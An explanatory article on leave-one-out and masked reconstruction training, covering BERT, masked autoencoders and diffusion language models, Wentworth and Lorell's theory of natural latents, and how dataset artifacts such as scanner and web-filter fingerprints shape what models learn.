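# Leave-one-out reconstruction as a test of what a learned representation encodes

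## Predicting a hidden part from the rest

If one word is missing from the sentence "The dog buried its bone in the garden", most English speakers can restore it or suggest something close. Many machine-learning models learn by the same exercise, predicting a hidden part of a text or an image from the parts that remain visible. In *leave-one-out reconstruction*, the model predicts each part of an input from all the other parts.

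A model that restores "bone" in "the dog buried its bone" may have learned about dogs and their habits, or only that "buried its bone" is a common string in its training text. The correct answer alone does not show which. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training leads a model to concepts that people share or to regularities peculiar to its dataset.

The *representation* of an input is the set of internal numbers that a model computes from the input and uses to make predictions. A *latent variable*, or latent, is a quantity that we don't observe directly but infer from the observed parts or use to explain them. For example, the subject of a passage is a latent because it affects which words occur, even if no single word states it.

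### The loss

Write an input as $N$ parts, $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The parts may be the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the amino acids of a protein. Let $x_{-i}$ stand for all the parts except the $i$-th, and let $q(x_i \mid x_{-i})$ be the probability that the model gives to the true value of part $i$ after seeing the others. The log loss of leave-one-out reconstruction is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(x_i \mid x_{-i}).$$

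If the model gives "bone" a probability of one half, that word adds about 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the dataset. For continuous parts such as pixels, developers usually minimise the squared error instead. *MIMEx* (2023) points out that this is equivalent if one treats the hidden value as normally distributed around the prediction with a variance of one.

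With its sign reversed, the sum is the *pseudo-log-likelihood*, which the statistician Julian Besag proposed in 1975 for spatial data, where the value at each site depends on the values at neighbouring sites. It used every site, whereas his earlier "coding" technique had used only sites that were not neighbours of one another. *Julian Besag FRS, 1945–2010* (Green, 2011) reproduces the original passage, in which Besag warned that the quantity is not the true log-likelihood unless the parts are completely independent. Green describes the product of these conditional probabilities as "evidently not the joint probability of anything".

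The leave-one-out loss can miss uncertainty about the whole. Suppose that two coins always land the same way up, heads half of the time. The probability of two heads is one half, so the true log loss of that outcome is $\log 2$. But each coin determines the other, so both conditional probabilities equal 1 and the leave-one-out loss is zero. Likewise, *Transparency at the Source* (2023) notes that the probability of a sentence does not factor into the probabilities of its words with each one masked in turn.

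*Masked prediction* is the general case, in which the program hides any chosen set of parts $K$ and the model predicts them from the visible ones. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, define its loss as an average over a mask schedule $\mu$, the rule, usually random, that decides which parts to hide and how many:

$$L_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{K \sim \mu}\left[-\log q(x_K \mid x_{\text{visible}})\right].$$

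A schedule that hides one part at a time, each equally often, gives the leave-one-out loss divided by $N$. If the schedule hides everything, the model has no context and the loss is the true log loss of the whole input. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) obtains an intermediate case, the "$k$-pseudolikelihood", by hiding each set of $k$ parts with equal probability.

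One reason to hide several parts together is to save computation. Exact leave-one-out training needs a separate run of the network for every part of every input. *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (2019) describes this as too computationally heavy for long sequences and large models.

### From denoising to masking

An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that turns the input into a representation and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it. If the representation is as large as the input, the network can copy the input and learn nothing of interest. Vincent and colleagues proposed the denoising autoencoder in 2008 to prevent this. Hamilton reproduces their method in *Autoencoders and self-supervision*. It sets a fixed share of the input's components, chosen at random, to zero and trains the network to rebuild the clean original. Copying no longer works because the network has to fill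 in the missing components. Vincent and colleagues traced denoising with autoencoders back to work from 1987, but their own aim was to learn a better representation rather than to produce a cleaner image.

Hiding also changes which features are worth storing. If a sensor's readings contain a lot of random noise, an autoencoder that sees the whole input can cut its error substantially by storing that noise. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show in a mathematical model that this gain disappears once the program hides the sensor, because no other reading predicts its noise. Storing what the sensor has in common with the others still helps. The sensor's noise is an example of *nuisance variation*, variation in the input that is irrelevant to the concept of interest.

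In language, the turning point was BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a Google text model trained by hiding 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and predicting them. The idea came from the Cloze test, a 1953 psychological test in which people supply missing words. Without masking, a network that reads in both directions through many layers could indirectly use each word to predict itself, which would make the task trivial. BERT predicts only the chosen tokens, whereas a denoising autoencoder rebuilds the whole input. A mask symbol replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, a random token replaces 10%, and 10% stay as they are, so that the model does not come to depend on a symbol that never appears in ordinary text.

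The smaller BERT model averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while OpenAI's GPT, which had nearly the same architecture but read only from left to right, averaged 75.1. Masking may not account for the whole difference, because BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage followed another. A year later, *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) described BERT's training as a randomised way of maximising Besag's pseudolikelihood.

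This approach took longer to succeed with images. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* that hiding only a few patches makes the task too easy, because a network can extend nearby lines and textures without understanding the objects in the scene. They therefore hid 75% of the patches and measured the squared error only on those. After further training with labels, their largest model classified 87.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, the best result at the time among methods that used only ImageNet data.

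### Masked training in 2026

The largest language models instead train on next-token prediction, whose loss is $-\sum_i \log q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. The model predicts each word from only the words before it, so it cannot use "in the garden" to predict "bone". But the log-probabilities add up to the exact log-likelihood of the text, and the model can write one word at a time.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with the same architecture and recipe on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. In each pair, one model learned to predict masked tokens from the context on both sides, and the other learned to predict the next token from the preceding ones. The masked models did better at classification and retrieval, and the next-token models did better at generation. These differences remained after a further 50 billion tokens of training on the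 opposite objective. For example, a masked model with 400 million parameters still beat a converted next-token model with 1 billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models in each pair differed in both training objective and reading direction, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

Masked text encoders are still widely used for tasks other than writing. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists retrieving documents for chatbots, filtering training data and scoring answers during reinforcement learning. *NeoMME* (2026) names ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT as the recent successors to BERT. Park and colleagues trained encoders on 8.8 trillion tokens and found that their fine-tuned scores on practical tasks levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion, while the training loss, which measures how well they fill in masked text, kept falling.

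Masked prediction can also generate text. A *masked diffusion language model* starts from a sequence of blanks, fills in a few, and repeats until none remain. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe its training as BERT's with one main change: the share of hidden tokens, $t$, varies at random between 0 and 1. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{K}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in K} -\log q(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})\right],$$

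and it is never smaller than the true log loss of the text. The two coins show what the random rate adds. With probability $t^2$ the program hides both coins, and the model, which predicts them separately, pays $\log 2$ for each. When it hides only one, the loss is zero. Dividing by $t$ and averaging over all rates gives exactly $\log 2$, the true value that leave-one-out reconstruction missed.

Several companies and research groups have built such models at scale. LLaDA has versions with 8 to 100 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion has versions with 3 to 35 billion. Google's Gemma Diffusion belongs to the same family but replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks. These models generate text quickly but take more computation to train. An earlier estimate was that they need 16 times as much as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood. Wang, He and colleagues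 (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models and lowered the figure to 12.8 for models that mask the full sequence, and to 3.0 for a design that works from left to right in blocks of four tokens, which is already close to next-token prediction.

The method suits biology well because proteins and DNA have less of a natural left-to-right order than text. Kuleshov and colleagues cite ESM3, a masked diffusion protein model with up to 100 billion parameters, and Nucleotide Transformer, which applies the approach to DNA.

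### An objective and a test

All of these systems are trained with a reconstruction loss, which shapes their representations. Reconstruction can also be used to test a model, however it was trained. These tests come in two kinds.

One kind of test measures how well a representation predicts a part of the input that was left out. The researcher computes the representation from $x_{-i}$, uses it to predict $x_i$, and records the loss. *Masked Language Model Scoring* applies this to whole sentences and uses the pseudo-log-likelihood to score their fluency. Such scores need a baseline, because even a perfect model cannot predict every hidden word with certainty. *Transparency at the Source* gets a baseline from an artificial grammar, for which a formula gives the exact probability of each masked word.

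The other kind measures whether the representation stays the same when a part is removed. The researcher computes it with and without part $i$ and compares the results. The energy of an isolated gas passes easily if the parts are the states of the gas at different times. As *Natural Latents* observes, energy is conserved, so any one of those states is enough to calculate it. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) makes a related comparison using a model's outputs, masking one word of a sentence and measuring how far BERT's predictions for the upcoming words shift.

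A representation can do well when tested on whether its information survives the removal of a word, but badly when tested on predicting the missing word, or the reverse. We can still tell that a sentence is in English after removing almost any word, but knowing this hardly narrows down what the missing word is. Knowing the word just before the gap narrows it down a good deal, but this information is lost if that word is deleted too.

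### Concepts, shortcuts and ways to tell them apart

A *human-shared concept* is a distinction that people also draw and that holds outside the training dataset, such as the distinction between dogs and cats. A *shortcut* is a regularity that predicts well in the training dataset but fails on data collected differently. Suppose a set of chest X-rays comes from two hospitals, and the one with sicker patients places a metal marker in the corner of each image. The marker then helps a model fill in a hidden patch of diseased lung. At a third hospital, which puts the same marker on every image, the marker no longer helps.

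Many features are neither shortcuts nor human concepts. Adragna, in a forum comment, gives the example of dogs with three legs and grey fur. These dogs share the general properties of dogs and some further properties, as do countless other subsets of dogs. Such a regularity can be real and useful for prediction even if people don't use it. Evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts is therefore not evidence that it has found human concepts.

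Researchers have three main tools for telling these cases apart. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a frozen representation. A *representational similarity* score measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one system, such as a model, match those in another, such as a group of people. A *spurious-feature test* checks a model on data where a known shortcut no longer works, such as X-rays with the markers swapped.

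There are three views of what a model learns from reconstruction. The first is that it learns concepts any observer of the same data would share. The most exact version of this view is the theory of *natural latents*, which are latents that account for what the parts have in common and can still be recovered when parts are missing. The second is that the model learns whatever its dataset makes predictable, whether or not people have a name for it. The third is that what the model learns depends on the designer's choices of what to hide and what to predict, including the mask schedule and whether the target is the hidden part itself or a representation of it.

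## The view that reconstruction finds concepts any observer would share

A small child can learn the word "apple" from one to three examples. John Wentworth, who develops the theory of natural latents with David Lorell, takes this as evidence that the child already had the category before hearing the word. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible images, and a rule for "contains an apple" could assign yes or no to each of them separately. A learner with no prior expectations would therefore need a label for every possible image to single out one rule. Wentworth reasons that a child who needs so few labels must already have narrowed the options to a small set of candidate categories, mostly by looking at the world without labels, and that the word then attaches to one of them.

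People also understand each other even though no two of them have seen the same apples, so whatever process produces the candidates must produce roughly the same ones in different people. Wentworth extends the point to dogs and neural networks, which can also learn human words. They usually need many more examples than a child does, but far fewer than a learner without expectations would need according to the counting argument.

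The general claim is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan describe in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). The hypothesis is that small, high-level summaries of complicated systems exist and that many different cognitive systems learn to use the same ones. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction. It can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise soon washes out any effect the hairs might have on the mouse. An animal with very different goals would still find it more useful to track the cat's position than the movement of its hairs.

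One reader replied to Wentworth's counting argument that the choice of architecture excludes almost every rule before the network has seen any images. A network with a trillion parameters of 64 bits each can represent at most $2^{64 \text{ trillion}}$ rules, a tiny fraction of the $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible ones. Evolution may also have excluded most rules for children before birth. Even in the third trimester, fetuses turn their heads more often towards an upright face-like pattern than towards an inverted one. If inborn expectations do most of the narrowing, people may share concepts because they share a kind of brain, and another kind of observer might not share them. The theory of natural latents offers a way around this problem, because its main theorem holds regardless of how the observers acquired their concepts.

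### Mediation and redundancy

A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if the parts of the input are independent of one another once we know it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_N \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(x_i \mid \Lambda).$$

If a die has an unknown bias, the early rolls help us predict the later ones because they carry information about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from the others, so the bias mediates between the rolls. However, mediation alone is a weak requirement, because a complete record of every roll also mediates, since it leaves nothing to predict.

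*Redundancy* limits how much a latent may contain. In its weak form, we must be able to recover the latent from all the parts but one. For example, we can estimate the die's bias nearly as well from 999 rolls as from 1,000. In its strong form, any single part must be enough, as when a thermometer anywhere in a bucket of water at equilibrium gives the temperature of the whole bucket.

We can't estimate a die's bias well from one roll, so the bias fails strong redundancy over single rolls. But if we treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as another, either part gives a good estimate. Similarly, we can't learn from a single dog that dogs usually have four legs, because that dog may have three, but we can learn it from any random thousand dogs. Grouping doesn't help when there is too little data. Three flips of a biased coin, for example, have no good natural latent, because anything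 we could recover from one flip would amount to that flip's result, which we can't determine from the other two.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, at least approximately. *Natural Latents* uses the strong form of redundancy and measures its error for part $i$ by the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, the uncertainty in bits that remains about the latent after we see that part. The mediation error, also in bits, measures how far the parts are from being independent given the latent. Researchers who test a trained model by comparing its representation with and without one part of the input are in effect checking weak redundancy.

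### Why two observers would share a natural latent

The theory rests on the fact that a latent that mediates between the parts determines every latent that is redundant across them. Suppose that $M$ mediates between two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, so that they are independent given $M$, and that we can compute $R$ exactly from either part. Given $M$, the value of $R$ computed from $X_1$ is then independent of the value computed from $X_2$. But these two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. $R$ therefore has only one possible value once we know $M$, so $M$ determines $R$.

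For example, suppose the parts are small patches from a picture of a red bicycle, each showing some of its paintwork. We can read the colour from any patch. A latent that left out the colour could not mediate, because red in one patch would still help us predict red in another. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* similarly restates the theorem as the claim that a mediator between two groups of parts contains essentially all the information they have in common.

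The result weakens gradually when its conditions hold only approximately. In an example from *Natural Latents*, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does the same again. The two medians usually match, but they may differ if the coin is almost fair. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches and the median is approximately redundant across them, so the bias should nearly determine the median. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median.

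Every other mediator contains at least the information in a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator. Wentworth and Lorell therefore call it a *minimal latent*. It is also the largest redundant latent. If two people each find a natural latent over the same parts, each can calculate the other's from their own.

The *translatability theorem* applies this to two observers, Alice and Bob, whose models may use different latents. It makes three assumptions:

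- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the observables.
- They agree on how to divide the observables into $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Each one's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ according to that person's own model.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. For the converse, suppose Bob uses the whole of $X_1$ as his latent. This is a mediator, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ alone. Bob could also have chosen $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ alone as well, which makes it strongly redundant.

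The guarantee is only that Bob can recover Alice's latent from his own, which may contain a great deal that hers lacks. If Alice is a person and Bob is a much larger AI model, her natural concepts are somewhere in the information he uses, provided that the two of them make the same predictions about the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that neural networks converge in practice, including the work behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that different models are approaching a common representation.

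### Finding the latent by resampling

The theorem applies to a latent that somebody has already proposed. Wentworth and Lorell also give a way to construct one from the distribution of the data alone:

1. Take an input $x$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_N$.
2. For each $i$, hide $x_i$ and draw a replacement $x'_i$ at random from the distribution of that part given all the others. Use the original values of the others every time.
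3. Stack the replacements to obtain $x' = (x'_1, \dots, x'_N)$.

The stacked result is the latent, with the distribution

$$P(x' \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(X_i = x'_i \mid x_{-i}).$$

The closest link between the theory and masked training is that the factors on the right are exactly the probabilities that leave-one-out reconstruction trains a model to give. A perfectly trained model could therefore carry out the construction by hiding each part in turn, sampling from its own prediction and collecting the samples.

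Suppose several thermometers sit in the same bucket and each has its own random error. If we hide one reading, we can estimate the temperature fairly precisely from the others, but not the hidden thermometer's error. The replacement reading therefore reflects almost the same temperature but has a new random error. After we replace every reading this way, the new set shares little with the old one except the temperature. Medina Moreira and colleagues found a similar effect in training, where masking removes the benefit of storing a sensor's own noise.

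If some latent over three or more parts has mediation error $\epsilon_m$ and strong redundancy error $\epsilon_r$, the resampled latent is guaranteed to have a redundancy error of at most $9\epsilon_m + 7\epsilon_r$ and a mediation error no larger than its redundancy error. So if a good natural latent exists, resampling produces one that is not too much worse.

Wentworth and Lorell checked this on an artificial system with a known answer. The hidden quantity $\theta$ follows a standard normal distribution and is measured 24 times, each time with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. They computed the resampled latent from the distribution of the measurements alone and compared its errors with those of $\theta$.

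| Error, in bits | Known latent $\theta$ | Resampled latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

The resampled latent does about as well as the true one on all three. The large error in the middle row comes from the system rather than the method. One measurement gives 1.16 bits of information about $\theta$ and all 24 give 3.30 bits, so an observer who sees only one misses 2.14 bits, while an observer who sees 23 misses 0.03 bits.

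The check also limits the errors of every other latent for this system. For each one, $9\epsilon_m + 7\epsilon_r$ must be at least 2.13 bits, so an exact mediator must have a strong redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits. One of the two authors later said that ruling out better latents in this way is the construction's main use. To find latents in a trained network, that author would rather pick out a candidate signal by other means and then check whether it satisfies the conditions.

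The translatability theorem requires a latent that we can calculate from each part, but the resampled latent is partly random. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell tried to close this gap by proving that if an approximate latent of the random kind exists, so does a comparable one of the calculable kind. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how two readers, Alfred and Jeremy, spent some 20 hours on the proof before finding a fatal flaw in one step. A new proof followed in August 2026.

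### How much two views can share

A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. For the two coins that always land the same way up, the shared result is an exact natural latent, because each coin reveals it and it explains all of their agreement. Now suppose that, with a probability of 1%, we replace the second coin's result with that of an independent toss. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows that the mutual information, which measures how much one coin tells us about the other, falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the information that both people can extract with certainty falls from 1 bit to zero. Every combination of results is now possible, so two calculations, one from each coin, are certain to agree only if both ignore the coins.

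Information theorists named the two relevant quantities in the 1970s. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest amount that each observer can extract exactly from their own view. The Wyner common information is the size of the simplest latent that mediates exactly between the views. Mutual information always lies between the two, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. For a fair coin and a copy with 10% errors, the Gács–Körner value is 0 bits and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. The Wyner value is 0.873 bits, so a latent that fully explains the coins' agreement must contain more information than the coins share.

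A July 2026 follow-up analyzed two Gaussian views, meaning two measurements that jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Unless the correlation is perfect, no non-trivial exact natural latent exists. Such a latent would require some feature of one view to have a correlation of exactly 1 with some feature of the other, but no pair of features can be more strongly correlated than the views themselves.

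For approximate latents, a sum rule connects the errors. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the views, such as two camera feeds of the same room. The term $I(X;Y \mid \Lambda)$ is the agreement that the latent leaves unexplained, which is its mediation error. The redundancy error $I(\Lambda;Y \mid X)$ is what the second feed would still reveal about the latent to someone who has seen the first, and $I(\Lambda;X \mid Y)$ is the reverse. Then, for any latent and any distribution,

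$$I(\Lambda;X \mid Y) + I(\Lambda;Y \mid X) = I(\Lambda;X,Y) - I(X;Y) + I(X;Y \mid \Lambda).$$

The proof uses only the chain rule for information. Together, the two feeds carry the information $Y$ has about the latent plus whatever $X$ adds, so $I(\Lambda;X \mid Y) = I(\Lambda;X,Y) - I(\Lambda;Y)$. Applying the chain rule to $X$ and the latent in either order gives the same total information about $Y$, so $I(X;Y) + I(\Lambda;Y \mid X) = I(\Lambda;Y) + I(X;Y \mid \Lambda)$. Solving this for $I(\Lambda;Y \mid X)$ and adding the result to the first equation cancels $I(\Lambda;Y)$ and gives the sum rule.

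If the latent has to explain all the agreement, the last term is zero, and the redundancy errors add up to whatever the latent contains beyond the mutual information. For Gaussian views with a positive correlation, the simplest exact mediator contains $\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$ bits, while the views share $\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$. The difference is $\log_2(1+\rho)$. With this split equally, each observer misses

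$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho) \text{ bits.}$$

This rises towards half a bit as the views become nearly identical. It falls to zero only when they are exactly identical, because either view can then serve as the latent.

Perhaps surprisingly, the error grows as the views become more alike, and the biased die shows why. If Alice and Bob each watch a long run of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information, however many rolls she has already seen. Longer runs make both estimates more precise, but adding the other person's data would still halve the variance.

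The half-bit floor is a small loss of precision when the views are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.999, for example, they share about 4.5 bits. A latent that leaves a little of their agreement unexplained can reduce the loss further. For nearly identical views, the best compromise brings both kinds of error down to about 0.21 bits. Discrete concepts can come much closer to the ideal. If a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, any batch of 1,000 flips is almost certain to show which, and the batches are independent once the bias is known. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* acknowledges that the structure of the universe "is not even approximately jointly Gaussian". Although the sum rule holds for any distribution, the half-bit floor may not apply outside the Gaussian case.

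### When predictions agree only approximately

Alice and Bob must also make exactly the same predictions, which two real observers never do. Wentworth and Lorell found that this assumption matters more than they had hoped. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that receives a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to it. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about $2^{-50}$.

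About 50 bits of evidence would persuade either Alice or Bob to adopt the other's opinion, so their probability distributions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure of distance. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. A small difference in predictions, by this measure, can therefore accompany a very large difference in concepts.

Readers questioned whether this is a fault. Alice and Bob hold opposite theories of the channel, and a short scientific paper can change its readers' concepts just as drastically. Resampling the latents also improves the result. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the data. Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of parts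 grows. For a person and a model whose predictions differ slightly, the outcome thus depends on where they differ, not just on the average size of the difference.

### What the theory leaves open

Jenner and colleagues reviewed the programme in 2023 and found the general idea plausible but the mathematics weaker than its supporters claimed. One of their objections concerns how a mind encodes information. Some functions, such as those used in cryptography, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores Alice's concept in a form scrambled by such a function, he has all of her information but cannot use it. The translatability theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could find or compute it.

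They also object that whether information is redundant depends on how we divide the world into parts. For example, two particles on a line might always be either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals which side both are on, so the positions carry redundant information. Physicists can describe the same particles just as well by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and in that description the redundancy disappears. The translatability theorem handles this by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on the division.

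Wentworth and Lorell answer that most reasonable divisions lead to the same latents. We can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome, and we get roughly the same group of animals each time. Similarly, in their gas example, many ways of choosing well-separated regions lead to the same temperature. These examples make the claim plausible, but Jenner and colleagues note that there is no theory for extracting the right division from a system. In a masked model, the designer chooses the division by cutting text into tokens or an image into patches.

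They also complained that the theorems of the time often described only infinite limits, while most concepts we care about apply at finite distances. The rotation speed of a gear, for example, is a useful summary to someone standing beside it but irrelevant in another galaxy. *Natural Latents*, which appeared two years later, largely answers this complaint, because its theorems cover as few as two parts and state the size of each error. Their complaint about the lack of experiments was harder to answer with mathematics. Wentworth had presented the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but almost two years after he announced a project to test it, no major test had appeared.

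One reviewer later recalled an exchange with Wentworth in which they seemed not to disagree much on the specifics. The reviewer still thought Wentworth's writing about the programme was "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's own views.

Strong redundancy also fits some everyday concepts badly. A single atom of a dog could equally belong to a cat or an elephant, and even a patch of grey fur is not enough to identify the animal. The information that identifies it as a dog is spread across many parts. Weak redundancy is too weak a condition, because we can still recognise the dog after removing far more than one atom. Wentworth and Lorell have looked for a condition in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The obvious version fails because one can build artificial codes in which any 2% of the parts reveal a message and any smaller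 share reveals nothing.

### Which of the many latents a mind would learn

Even where natural latents exist, there may be too many of them. Countless subsets of dogs, such as Adragna's example of grey dogs with three legs, can each have a natural latent, and no system could learn them all. The objection is that mediation and redundancy are not enough to predict which ones a capable system will learn, so the theory needs a further principle.

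One reply, made to a similar objection, is that some latents apply to much more of the world than others. The common features of cats are found in cats all over the Earth. The genome of one cat is found in all of that cat's cells but hardly anywhere else, so it is less likely to matter to a randomly chosen observer, though an observer who often meets that cat has reason to care about it. The critic answered that breadth is a poor guide to importance. A mouse has to avoid the cat every time, and the few facts that keep the mouse alive may matter more to it than what the world's cats have in common.

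Wentworth and Lorell also compare concepts to books on a shelf. Observers may choose different books, but the environment determines which ones are available. This assumes that the available concepts are separate, which the theorems do not show. Jenner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rotating gear. One observer might track its speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two, and there are infinitely many possible weightings. The mathematics identifies the redundant information as a whole, without dividing it into speed and temperature.

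The theorem also doesn't show that a mind will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons why it might. The first is that an observer with limited memory who doesn't know what it will have to predict should keep everything relevant and nothing else, and a natural latent is the smallest summary that does so. The second is that speakers who have seen different dogs need their words to refer to something each can work out from their own experience. Dogs are a problem for the memory argument, though, because their shared properties include a genome of roughly 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody remembers and few people have measured. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an open question why people still organise their thinking around the category.

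### From observers of the same data to people

Even if all these difficulties have solutions and masked training does lead a model to the natural latents of its dataset, some of those latents could still be shortcuts. Suppose a dataset contains chest X-rays from two hospitals whose scanners produce slightly different levels of brightness. Every patch of an image shows which scanner made it, so the scanner's identity is strongly redundant, and any latent that mediates between the patches must include it. A small tumour appears in only one patch, so it fails the redundancy condition. Resampling removes noise confined to one patch but preserves nuisance variation that affects the whole image.

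A radiologist who studied these images closely enough would also notice the scanner, so observers of the same data do share this latent. But it is not a human-shared concept in the sense that matters here, because it does not separate the sick from the healthy at a third hospital. A dataset with many scanners, each used on patients of every kind, would help, because the scanner would still be a natural latent of the images but would no longer predict disease.

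People and models also learn from different observations. A child handles, drops and eats apples, whereas an image model learns from photographs that people chose to take, at a scale that suits human eyes. The evidence that today's models form similar concepts may partly reflect their shared training on human photographs and text. Observers that learned from other instruments, at the scale of molecules or galaxies, might form different concepts without being wrong.

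One of the theory's two authors has warned against applying it directly to large language models, saying that anyone who tries is probably deeply confused about natural abstraction, language and intelligence. The language-learning argument concerns people, who have similar brains and live in the same world, and the translatability theorem concerns observers who make identical predictions about identical parts. A masked model and the person using it don't exactly fit either description. Many of the things people care about also can't be recovered from the usual sensors. For example, two friends may both know that a photograph shows a married couple, although nothing in the pixels shows that they are married.

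## The view that reconstruction learns whatever the dataset makes predictable

The lowest average loss that any model can reach in leave-one-out reconstruction is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(X_i \mid X_{-i}),$$

where each term is the uncertainty that remains about one part once we know all the others. Every term depends only on the distribution of the dataset. A model can approach this minimum by using any dependence between the parts, whether it exists because dogs bury bones or because a website prints the same footer on every page. On this view, a model therefore learns whatever its dataset makes predictable.

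### Why redundancy cannot identify an artifact

A scanner's tint that affects every patch of an image is as redundant as the colour of the bicycle in *Natural Latents*.

Two collections of tissue images could match pixel for pixel even if the redness in them had different causes. In one, half of the patients have a disease that reddens the tissue. In the other, all the patients are healthy, but half of the images come from a scanner that adds exactly the same red. The two collections have the same distribution, so the redness satisfies mediation and redundancy equally well in both, and the same training would produce the same model. We therefore can't determine from the distribution alone whether the redness comes from the disease or the scanner. The translatability theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes that both observers already make the same predictions about the same images,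 including their tint.

Information about data collection can settle the question. If a laboratory scans one slide on two machines, any difference between the images must come from the scanning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends using matched images to improve pathology models after pretraining.

### Traces of collection in text and scans

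Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied seven large text collections, all filtered from the same public archive of web pages. They trained a small language model to distinguish text from two of them, C4 and FineWeb, and it was right about 87% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, bullet points and other formatting, the model's accuracy fell to 72%, so formatting accounted for only part of the difference between the collections.

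In a third collection, DCLM-Baseline, the program that extracted the text very often inserted line breaks between sentences. A few sentences are enough to show this pattern, which helps a model predict where the other breaks are.

Differences like these affect how well a model predicts new text. Mansour and Heckel measured this by *perplexity*, which is lower when predictions are better. A perplexity of 30 means roughly that predicting the next token is as hard as picking among 30 equally likely tokens. A next-token model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new C4 text but 54.8 on text from DCLM-Baseline. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline reached 32.3 on the DCLM-Baseline text. The collections also differ in subject matter, so not all of this gap comes from artifacts.

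Hospitals leave similar traces in microscope images because they stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten models of such images. A simple classifier using the representations of one model, Phikon, identified the hospital with 98.7% accuracy but the type of cancer with only 82.9%, choosing among five options each time. In nine of the ten models, the images with the most similar representations came from the same hospital more often than they showed the same type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 such models, none of which was fully robust to differences between hospitals.

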